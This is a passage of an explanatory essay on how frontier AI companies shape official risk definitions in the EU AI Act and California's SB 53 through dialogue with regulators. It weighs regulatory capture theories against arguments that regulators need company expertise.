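# How AI Companies Influence Official Definitions of AI Risk Through Dialogue with Regulators

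## How a risk becomes official and where AI companies take part

Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence have to decide which dangers their rules cover. They write the decision into a definition in a statute, a list in a code, or the scope of a government testing programme. This wording is an official risk definition, and it sets which harms count and how large they must be. Officials usually write it in continuing contact with the companies that build the models. Regulatory dialogue is the general name for this contact, which includes consultations, meetings, workshops, joint testing and working groups.

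The few companies that build frontier AI matter most here. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many of the examples come from two laws. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the "systemic risk" of such models and uses the term "provider" for the company that places one on the market. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, regulates "catastrophic risk" and uses the term "developer" instead.

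If a harm falls inside the definition, the company has to test for it, report on it, and pay for the staff, computing time and outside evaluators needed. A harm outside the definition may still be illegal under another law, as fraud and discrimination are, but these rules don't require the company to look for it before releasing a model.

### The forms of regulatory dialogue

The forms of dialogue between AI companies and policymakers differ mainly in who else can hear the company and answer it. When an agency asks for public comments, anyone can send a written submission, and the agency often publishes the submissions. In a private meeting, company staff talk to an official or a legislator, and outsiders may learn only that the meeting took place. At an expert workshop, company researchers, academics and civil servants usually discuss a technical matter, such as how to measure a dangerous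 ability. Under a testing agreement, a company lets an institute such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine a model, often before release. Companies and their trade associations also send legislators wording for a draft bill, or amendments to one.

Companies and regulators stay in contact after a rule exists. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary tool according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), gives providers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Providers that signed the Code have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, to apply it consistently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered model safety, systemic risk management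 and copyright.

### One harm, from name to legal duty

Before binding rules can cover a risk, such as an AI model helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, somebody has to name it as a problem for AI policy. No official controls that step, and joint papers are influential in it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed rules for models with capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its first example was a model that allows a non-expert to design and synthesise new biological or chemical weapons. Some of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and others at universities, think tanks and a law firm. Some contributed through a workshop on the draft, and a notice in the paper warns that authorship does not imply an employer's endorsement. The group also conceded that its definition was too imprecise for regulatory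 use, and wanted a wider range of people to settle what the rules should cover.

Officials next choose which evidence to rely on from work by universities, testing institutes and companies. Two studies from February 2026 illustrate how much this choice matters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference well within chance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI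 raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes the possibility of no benefit.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices only on computer-based tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, and they beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline. These results are compatible with those of the laboratory trial, since cell culture requires manual skill that answering questions about it does not. But an official who reads only the laboratory trial will think the danger smaller than one who reads only the computer study. The laboratory trial also tested models from mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed.

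Companies can take part in this step by running tests themselves or by giving outsiders access to their models. The models in the laboratory trial ran without their safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and that normally only the developer can switch off. Hong and colleagues registered their trial in advance and used independent adjudication, which makes it harder for anyone with a stake in the outcome to influence it. Which result a developer would want is not obvious, because a finding of little effect suits a company that hopes for light regulatory duties but embarrasses one that has warned strongly about the danger.

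The harm then needs a category, which EU legislators supplied in the AI Act. *Recital 110*, an introductory passage that guides interpretation of the Act, points to risks that "international approaches" had already identified. These include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as the ways a model can make it easier to build a weapon, as well as cyberattacks, loss of control, bias, disinformation and damage to privacy. The Code of Practice later listed the weapons risk among the four that signatories must always assess. Independent experts chaired the drafting of the Code, which involved nearly 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers and others commented on successive drafts.

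Thresholds help determine which companies the category covers. Under Article 51, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, the law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can amend that figure, and a recital in the same edition calls for engagement with industry, scientists and civil society on the matter. A company can also contest the presumption by demonstrating that its model, given its capabilities, poses no systemic risk, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

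A good deal of money depends on these numbers. The chairs and vice-chairs who led work on the Code's safety chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In the statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to use its powers to keep the scope narrow. California set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and put the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that this leaves roughly five to eight companies. Each year a state department must consider, with input from industry, academics and others, whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered. The definition of catastrophic risk is not among the terms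 it must review, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

Another, less discussed threshold is the point at which a model's skill in, say, virology becomes dangerous. The EU and California name the weapons of concern but largely let companies propose how to recognise a model that could help build them. Signatories of the EU Code define their own risk tiers and must justify them to the AI Office. Californian developers describe their chosen capability thresholds in a safety framework, a document in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them.

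The last step is to impose duties on providers. Under Article 55, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, a provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, and may rely on the Code to show compliance. The Code sets deadlines for these duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory has two days to report an incident that disrupts critical infrastructure, ten days after learning of a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must also complete a full risk assessment before the model goes on sale, and keep the records for at least ten years.

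The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before the Commission requests information under Article 91, seeks access to a model under Article 92, or asks for changes, restrictions or a recall under Article 93. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that dialogue ahead of a request for access can cover internal testing and safeguards. Unlike in a voluntary testing agreement, the Commission can go ahead without the provider's agreement, and a provider that refuses access faces a fine.

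In California, AI companies shaped the duty to publish safety frameworks before any legislator drafted it. According to the findings in SB 53, major developers had already made publishing these frameworks an "industry best practice", though their reporting was uneven. The legislature then made the practice compulsory for large developers. Companies can therefore take part in a way that doesn't appear in meeting logs, by voluntarily adopting a procedure that later becomes the model for a law.

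### What "systemic risk" means in the AI Act

These processes all serve a one-sentence definition of systemic risk, Article 3(65), whose official wording appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they cause, or could foreseeably cause, harm to health and safety, fundamental rights, public security or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model into the many products that other firms build on it.

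The opening condition narrows the definition the most. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever a more capable model appears. If a weaker, older model could cause the same harm, a provider can argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models and therefore not systemic. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted the Commission to state that reading openly in its enforcement priorities. The list of protected interests broadens the definition, since almost any serious harm affects health, rights or society. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds this uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it, and leaves systemic risk as a flexible legal category. The meaning of the definition in practice still has to be settled, and much of that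 happens in dialogue with providers.

The Code settles part of it with a list of named risks. California used a numerical threshold. In AGORA's text of SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Under the Code, a signatory must assess whether its model could help with a biological attack even if the likely attack is small. A numerical threshold gives more certainty about size, but it can miss harm spread over many small incidents. Suppose a model, acting without human supervision, cheats 500,000 people out of $3,000 each. The total is $1.5 billion, yet if a court counted 500,000 incidents instead of one, the fraud would not legally be a catastrophe. Under the EU's wording, the scale of the fraud would count in favour of calling it systemic, though the provider could still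 reply that cheaper models do the same.

California also excludes information available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this broad type. For biological weapons, this brings the law close to the comparison in both novice studies, which measured what AI adds to an internet search. When evidence and a legal definition fit together like this, whoever designs the study can have some influence on whether the legal risk seems to exist.

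### Existential risk and present harms

Much of the argument about official definitions concerns existential risks and present harms. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes and violations of privacy. Neither the EU's definition of systemic risk nor California's definition of catastrophic risk contains the word "existential". Both address the concern through other terms, mainly loss of control, which the Code lists as a risk to assess and SB 53 covers as a model "evading the control" of its developer or user.

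The same harm can often go under either heading. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to find a weakness in a hospital's network and locks the patient records until the hospital pays. To the patients this is a present harm, and the police would call it extortion. To someone who studies frontier AI, it is also an early sign of a capability that, in a stronger model, could shut down a country's health system. An official who treats it as a present harm will count victims and ask about compensation, while one who treats it as an early sign will look to capability tests before release, which mostly take place inside the companies or with their help. Discrimination can also go under either heading. It happens now, often to one person at a time, but Recital 110 lists it among the possible systemic risks, and the Code includes it in the examples that signatories draw on when they compile their own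 lists.

Taking one group of risks seriously does not require neglecting the other. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the risks of current systems need urgent attention and that frontier rules should complement that work. But legislators have limited time and testing institutes have limited staff, so how they rank the risks can matter even when nobody disputes which ones deserve attention.

### Three views of the contact

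Researchers disagree about what dialogue between AI companies and regulators does. Some argue that it lets companies set the categories, because officials come to see the problem in the industry's terms and through its evidence. They consider this a form of regulatory capture, in which industry influence turns policy away from the public interest. Others argue that regulators cannot define the risks without the companies, which have the models, many of the test results and many of the people who understand them. A third group suspects that large developers seek safety rules to burden their rivals. These groups disagree about whether officials with their own expertise would have listed the same dangers, whether companies press for wider or narrower definitions, and who is worse off as a result. More than one of these views may be right about the same rule, since a regulator can need a company's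 evidence and still be misled by it.

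## The view that dialogue lets companies set the categories

The argument for this view begins with an official who must write a list of AI risks but knows little about how the models work. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, says that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those with expertise, and that the dominant technology companies supplying it have their own interests. People who hold this view rarely accuse AI companies of bribing officials or dictating laws.

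Suppose the official goes to a workshop where company researchers explain which dangers worry them most. She reads the companies' test results because there are few others, and borrows their terms because they are precise. The draft already has headings by the time outsiders see it, so a civil liberties group can argue about the wording under "cyberattack", but if it wants the list to cover police use of AI, it has to persuade her to add a heading.

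In interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), policy experts described several of these steps. One at a UK think tank said that companies use workshops and presentations to shape which harms policymakers see as important. An AI ethics researcher complained that developers keep attention on text and image generation and away from military, police and surveillance uses. When someone raises those uses, the researcher said, developers reply that the problem has nothing to do with them. A think-tank executive thought that companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with a company on technical points to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the military knows the numbers better and can always produce more.

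On this view, formal consultation comes too late to undo companies' influence on the categories. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the stage before a legislative proposal exists may be the most important, because it determines what the draft law looks like, and that powerful companies could be more involved than others at that stage.

### From acquiring a rule to supplying an idea

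The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it operates mainly for their benefit. This older theory of industry influence doesn't depend on workshops or expertise. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that readers now identify the article with "regulatory capture", although Stigler never used the phrase in it. In his account, an industry may want four things from the state: money, control over the entry of rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices.

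One of Stigler's examples is the truck weight limits that every American state had set by the early 1930s. Such limits have an engineering rationale, since heavy trucks damage roads. Stigler found that they were looser where farms had more trucks, where the roads were better, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the railway.

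Applied to AI, the theory predicts that thresholds and exemptions will be set where they burden the politically strongest companies least. A researcher at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the computing threshold in the AI Act, which would have narrowed the definition of advanced models, and to widen the exemption for open-source models. But the truck limits also followed the quality of the roads, as a legislature that cared only about the public would have wanted, so the same limit can serve both the public and the industry. An essay in ProMarket for the article's fiftieth anniversary praises it but argues that its most famous line, on who acquires regulation, claims too much.

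Stigler's account of capture doesn't depend on what officials believe. A bribe, a donation or a threat changes what an official stands to gain or lose from a decision without changing her opinion of the danger. In epistemic capture, she adopts the industry's categories and evidence, which changes her opinion, so she would make the same decision even if she had nothing to gain.

The legal scholar James Kwak calls a closely related process cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, which includes his chapter, explain that a regulator in this position begins to think like the companies she regulates and cannot easily imagine another approach. She may not be fully aware of this influence, and it would not appear in a register of gifts.

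Kwak's explanation is that officials more readily accept positions from people they see as members of their own group, people they know, and people of higher status. If so, officials will tend to rank AI dangers the way the researchers they admire do, even where no company has money at stake and nobody has lobbied. Carpenter and Moss suspect that cultural influence is better suited to promoting deregulation than to creating barriers against new firms, because all the firms in an industry can agree to call for lighter rules. By that reasoning, the harms most likely to be left off a list of AI risks are those that every developer would find expensive to measure.

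*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theory of information capture by Wendy Wagner, another legal scholar. In her theory, participants with ample resources gain an advantage in rulemaking by submitting large amounts of technical information. An official risk definition written under these conditions would depend on measurements that small organisations can't check, and fewer outsiders would comment on each successive draft.

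The sociologist Wendy Li's 2023 article, *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, takes its title from political theory. In that tradition, the first face of power is winning an open dispute, and the second is keeping a matter off the agenda. The third is shaping what people want or take for granted, so that no dispute arises. Wei and colleagues cite Li in discussing agenda-setting, through which regulators may adopt an industry's goals, norms and "models of risks and markets". An official influenced in this way could leave a harm out of the first draft of a list of AI risks without any company asking for its removal. The omission would leave hardly any trace, and the official would defend the draft sincerely.

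Companies can also influence officials through science, which Andrea Saltelli and colleagues (2022) treat as a distinct field of regulatory capture. A company may fund a laboratory, lend it computing power, or promote academics who already agree with it, without anyone having to say something they think is false. Official categories would then depend on what researchers have the money and equipment to measure. The choice of metric can also shape these categories. The AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the ultimate goal of AI ethics, though it covers hardly any of the problems. An official who relied on that metric might define discrimination as a property of generated content and overlook AI's effects on wages or inequality.

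Stigler's theory predicts a list of risks that is cheap for the strongest companies to comply with, while Kwak's allows for a list that company researchers believe in, even if testing for everything on it is very expensive. Costly duties on the largest developers would therefore be evidence against a simple version of Stigler's theory but not against Kwak's. This makes epistemic capture the better fit for an industry in which some firms publicly warn about their own products, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. If a cheap list and a costly one both confirm that companies set the categories, defenders of the theory need to specify what kind of list would count against it.

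### What 17 policy experts reported

Wei and colleagues held their interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with people who worked or had worked for Congress, five with academics and other researchers, six with people in American civil society, and four with people at European and British think tanks. The researchers contacted nobody then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer showed a table of ways companies influence policy, asked what to add, and asked which ways were most relevant to AI. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the other two settled disagreements.

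| Form of influence | What companies do | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Direct attention towards some problems, measures or rules and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials, speak at hearings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers, who may then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
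| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to expertise or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists and what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money or favours to politicians or their staff | 4 |
| Information overload | Submit more than officials can assess | 1 |

The pattern fits the epistemic version of the theory much better than an explanation based on money. Nearly every interviewee named agenda-setting, and only four considered donations and gifts an important channel at the time. On status, one interviewee said that elected officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as outdated and claim that it is "the builders" who really understand AI and therefore don't fear it.

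The interviews gave little support to some parts of the theory. Only one interviewee mentioned the overload Wagner describes, and the example was limited to company comments on a voluntary risk framework from the US standards agency NIST. Nobody suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry the way Kwak describes in finance. Most interviewees did not believe that American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, although many were uneasy about how much influence companies had.

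Interviewees treated agenda-setting as important in 15 of the 17 interviews, but that count does not measure how much it achieved. People who choose from a table may also recognise things they would not have thought of unprompted. The convenience sample left out the people who could have explained what the companies were trying to do. The interviews took place more than a year and a half before California enacted SB 53, so the interviewees could not have known how that law would define catastrophic risk. Much of what they described concerned arguments against regulating at all, such as the need to beat China, and had little to do with which risks belong on a list.

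Wei and colleagues anticipated much of this. They defend their use of interviews by arguing that most information about industry influence is not public, and that interviews in other studies stopped yielding new information with samples of this size or smaller. They explicitly don't claim that American AI policy is captured, and they warn that such an accusation may be premature while debates are still under way. They add that agenda-setting through voluntary commitments is not always harmful, and that technical discussion can improve a rule.

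### What 100 news articles contain

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, influence through markets, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public discussion. They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and recorded 249 instances. They use "epistemic capture" mainly for the capture of academic research and the media, which can lend legitimacy to the industry's account before officials hear it.

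The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 collected by seven experts, who had met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. To find the other 75, they searched Google News for the months around three AI summits, in Britain, South Korea and France, between October 2023 and March 2025, which returned 24,629 results. They kept only Reuters articles whose headlines included words such as "regulation", "summit", "antitrust" or the name of a large company. They chose Reuters because it ranked as the most reliable in an analysis of more than 11,000 news sites. This left 683 articles, which they reduced by hand to 181 before sampling 75 across the three periods.

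Two members of the team read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw, with excerpts as evidence. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, at least one in common in another 44, and none in common in the remaining 35. The pairs then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. For example, one reader had labelled a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of a government, but the team decided that the label required an explicit threat.

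The researchers say that discussion corrected slips and clarified vague definitions. But two informed readers initially agreed on nothing for a third of the articles, so another team might well have reached a total other than 249. The selection of articles mattered even more. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection and 3% of the Reuters sample. The revolving door, meaning moves between public office and industry jobs, appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. Experts who follow corporate influence had saved articles about it, and the researchers acknowledge that the collection deliberately focused on regulation and narrative capture. The Reuters figures better represent ordinary coverage, though the words used to filter headlines made disputes with large companies more likely to be included.

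The arguments that companies and politicians used are more informative about official risk definitions than the total is. The team found arguments that served to justify capture in 49 of the articles. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16% of all articles, and that it amounts to red tape, in 15%. Appeals to competitiveness appeared in 12%, and eight articles described both such appeals and a government that had adopted the industry's framing. This gives some support to the idea that officials adopt industry language. But these are arguments for fewer rules, and they give officials no basis for deciding whether to rank cyberattacks above discrimination. Many of the other labels, such as disregard for copyright or privacy law, concern how companies behave under existing rules.

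Journalists can also report a minister's speech or a court case much more easily than a closed workshop where civil servants settle a list of harms. If companies influence the media too, as Birhane and colleagues believe, some of their influence will go unreported, and the study may undercount influence through dialogue, the mechanism most relevant here. The researchers accept that their sample may be biased and that changes in Reuters' reporting could affect the results. They describe the study as mainly descriptive and interpretive, and write that it cannot establish effects on regulatory outcomes. Even so, they conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency. On their project page, they go further and say that the industry's control of narrative and regulation poses a significant threat to the rule of law. The coding shows that reports of corporate influence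 are common and varied, but the claim about the rule of law rests on a wider political judgement.

### A test in public comments

Wagner's theory is easier to check, because American agencies publish many of the comments they receive. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, checked its performance against comments they had annotated by hand, and compared different kinds of commenter. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence, business comments should have contained the most technical evidence.

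Businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than any other group except individuals. At equal length, comments from civil society organisations cited 2.3 times as many sources as those from businesses, and comments from universities 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

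This is the most direct test of the theory on AI policy so far, and its results go against a simple version of the theory. However, it covers only a limited part of the dialogue. The researchers removed reports that commenters had attached to their submissions, and these could contain the mass of technical material that Wagner describes. Their business category includes firms of every kind but not trade associations, which often speak for those firms. Trade associations formed a separate category and cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations went to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities. The number of citations is also weak evidence of whether an official was persuaded.

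The result is compatible with a stronger form of the argument, in which companies don't need to fill public comments with evidence because they have already made their case in private. Tran and colleagues themselves point to companies' advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. But influence that leaves few records is difficult to prove or disprove.

### What would prove that companies captured a definition

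Research on regulatory capture has long been criticised for weak evidence, a problem that Moss and Carpenter call an open secret in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. Scholars have often cited an 1892 letter as proof of capture. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal commission that regulated railways, because he expected the commission to adopt the "business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Moss and Carpenter object that the letter proves only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted. An internal message in which an AI company hoped to see a certain risk on an official list would have the same weakness.

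Carpenter and Moss also do not accept benefit to an industry as proof of capture. Almost every regulation helps somebody, so identifying the winners does not establish a regulation's purpose. Stigler, by contrast, thought that researchers could deduce the real purpose from who gained and who lost. Carpenter and Moss reserve the term "capture" for regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. A researcher who alleges capture should therefore provide an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute, and show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest. The researcher should also show that the industry acted deliberately and could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift. Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to cultural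 capture.

None of the three AI studies meets this standard for an official risk definition, and none set out to. Defining the public interest is difficult in itself. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts told Wei and colleagues that AI regulation should prevent harm, but between them they named 14 different goals, from privacy to competitiveness. A short list headed by biological weapons will look like good judgement to someone who thinks mass-casualty attacks matter most, and like evidence of capture to someone most worried about discrimination. To avoid assuming the answer, a researcher would have to say beforehand what a sound list would contain and why, for instance by asking specialists with no industry ties to rank harms by likelihood and severity.

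The shift in policy is easier to document when drafts survive, as they do for the EU's Code of Practice. Researchers can compare versions to see when a harm disappeared or a threshold rose, then check who had asked for the change and when. Timing alone would not show that companies caused the change, because governments and academics may have wanted it too. The case for company influence is much stronger if only companies asked for the change, officials gave no other reason for it, and those officials had resisted it before the meetings. The case is weaker if officials who had little contact with companies arrived at the same wording, or if the final text contains duties that the companies fought.

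The requirement of intent is the biggest problem for the idea of epistemic capture. Suppose a company's biologists sincerely but wrongly believe that AI-assisted pandemics are the gravest danger, and they persuade a ministry to prioritize them, so the ministry neglects fraud. The company has influenced the definition and the public is worse off, but this is not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition because nobody knowingly pushed the rule away from the public interest. Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss some cases, but accept this because they think false accusations are currently far more common. A critic of the AI companies can reasonably answer that the biologists' sincerity doesn't help the neglected victims. In such cases, it is clearer to say that a company shaped a definition, and to use "capture" only when there is evidence of intent.

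Proof of capture would not alone justify abolishing the rule. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation or a complete replacement, from weak capture, which reduces a rule's benefit without eliminating it. They also describe corrosive capture, in which firms make a rule less demanding than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. If companies persuaded officials to drop one harm from a list of five, the capture could be both corrosive and weak, and the duties covering the other four harms might still be well worth having.

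To help establish cause, researchers could randomly assign officials to a briefing by either company staff or independent specialists, then ask everyone to rank the same harms. A difference between the two groups' rankings would show that the source of advice can change an official's categories, although it would not prove that this had happened with any particular law.

Harms that never reached a draft remain the hardest omissions to explain, and they are the ones a critic would expect from the third face of power. Their absence could mean that companies had narrowed officials' view, that officials had considered the harms and left them to another law, or that nobody had thought of them. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need earlier evidence that officials knew of the harm, such as meeting minutes, a government report or a rejected submission.

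## The view that regulators cannot define the risks without the companies

People who favour close dialogue think regulators would define AI risks less well without the companies, which hold the unreleased models, many of the test results and the records of what goes wrong in use. An official who refused to meet the companies could protect herself from their influence, but she would have to list the risks from published papers and her own tests of public chatbots. Reiss (2012), writing about regulation in general, argues that industry can help regulators avoid harmful side effects. Reiss suggests that scholars should study empirically when a close relationship serves the public, instead of trading accusations of capture.

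### What companies learn first

A regulator who doesn't understand an industry may regulate the wrong things or write rules that backfire. Anderljung and colleagues think this problem is especially hard for frontier AI because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, either during training or after release, when customers train a model further on their own data or connect it to other software. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that a developer has to release a model to a million people before discovering some of the things it can do. An official sees only the cases that somebody reports, whereas the developer can watch for new abilities across all its users.

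Companies also tend to know first when a legal threshold is no longer a good measure of danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, on the assumption that more training makes a model more capable. OpenAI then released o1, which improves when it has more computing time to spend on a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. The staff who built these models knew about the change before any legislator could have.

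But companies don't know everything about their models. Anderljung and colleagues mention a user who discovered, years after GPT-3's release, that one odd string of characters made it malfunction. Companies also don't necessarily share what they know. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, assume that firms usually understand better than government how to prevent the harm they cause, but point out that firms have no motive to reveal this knowledge or spend money on using it. People who argue for dialogue therefore usually argue for legal powers too. Anderljung and colleagues considered voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection, and expected that self-regulation alone would not be enough. When they wrote in 2023, regulators could see little of what went on inside AI companies. The EU and California have since made some reporting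 compulsory.

### Cooperation with penalties behind it

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the economist and lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out the best-known theory of how to combine cooperation with legal powers. They start from a game in which a firm can comply with a rule or evade it, and an agency can cooperate with the firm or punish it. In a single round, the firm does better by evading and the agency does better by punishing, whatever the other does, but if both do so they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. When the two expect to meet again, cooperation can last because each can retaliate in the next round. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that the agency cooperate first, punish evasion, and forgive a firm that returns to compliance.

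*Responsive Regulation*, by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, describes an agency's options as a pyramid. Officials start at the base with persuasion, which should resolve most cases. If it fails, they move up to penalties, and at the top they can withdraw a company's licence. An agency with severe powers should rarely need them, since firms know they could face them if they refuse to cooperate. The EU's AI Office can follow the same order by holding a structured dialogue with a provider before the Commission uses its formal powers.

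Asking a company about a worrying test result before fining it could help an official who is trying to define a risk. She may learn why the test missed a dangerous skill and whether other tests have the same flaw. If she instead fines the company for the first such result it reports, its lawyers will probably check every later report before she sees it.

Ayres and Braithwaite see a serious problem with their own proposal, because the evidence on when regulators cooperate with companies fits a theory of productive cooperation and a theory of capture equally well. An earlier study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, by Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite, found that agencies were more cooperative when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors dealt repeatedly with the same firms, and when many inspectors came from that industry. Frontier AI regulation already meets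 at least the first of these conditions, since the heaviest duties fall on so few companies.

The usual protections against capture also make cooperation harder. An agency that regularly rotates its inspectors gives them less time to become too friendly with a firm, but also less time to earn its trust. Anderljung and colleagues still include rotation among the measures governments could consider, along with independent expertise, rulemaking that involves a wide range of interest groups, and waiting periods before former regulators can work for companies they oversaw. Rotation would be difficult for an AI regulator with only a few people who understand model testing.

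### A third party in the room

Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is tripartism, which gives a public-interest group the right to see all the information the regulator has, to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. In a unionised factory, for example, an elected safety representative would accompany the government inspector, attend the meetings that follow and receive the report. If the inspector did nothing about a dangerous machine, the representative could take the case to court.

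The third party could also be captured, so Ayres and Braithwaite want other groups to be free to compete for its place. They also insist that legal rights are not enough for a group without money or technical knowledge, and suggest public funding so that it can hire experts. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, an early critique, objects that they still underestimate how many ways interest groups exert influence and how subtle that influence can be. Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as "purely theoretical", and the experience of older industries is a better test of whether such arrangements work.

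The right to all information would be the hardest to grant in AI. Test results on biological weapons can include instructions that a terrorist could use, and Anderljung and colleagues advise governments to show sensitive information to only a small number of staff. A civil liberties group with a seat but no access to the results would be told that a risk was grave and be unable to check. Security clearance for a few of its members might help, but they could not then explain to the rest of the group why they had agreed to a decision.

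Ayres and Braithwaite also designed tripartism for applying existing rules, and they say a single group would be too narrow a basis for writing rules. This matters for official risk definitions because a union and a company can both want a safe machine, but a group worried about pandemics and a group worried about biased hiring may want different lists of AI risks. If regulators included only one of these groups, that choice would already decide part of the list.

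Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that some capture is desirable. In their game, an agency that gives some weight to a firm's interests is less tempted to punish it for minor faults after it has cooperated, so the firm can risk being open. *Regulatory capture and quality* (2017) reaches a related conclusion with a different model. If industry influence also improves the quality of rules, a politician should choose a regulator who starts out more opposed to the industry than the politician is, but whom the industry can win over by helping to improve the rule, rather than one immune to its influence. For AI, this would favour a sceptical official who changes her mind when a company brings her a better test.

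### Making firms plan for their own risks

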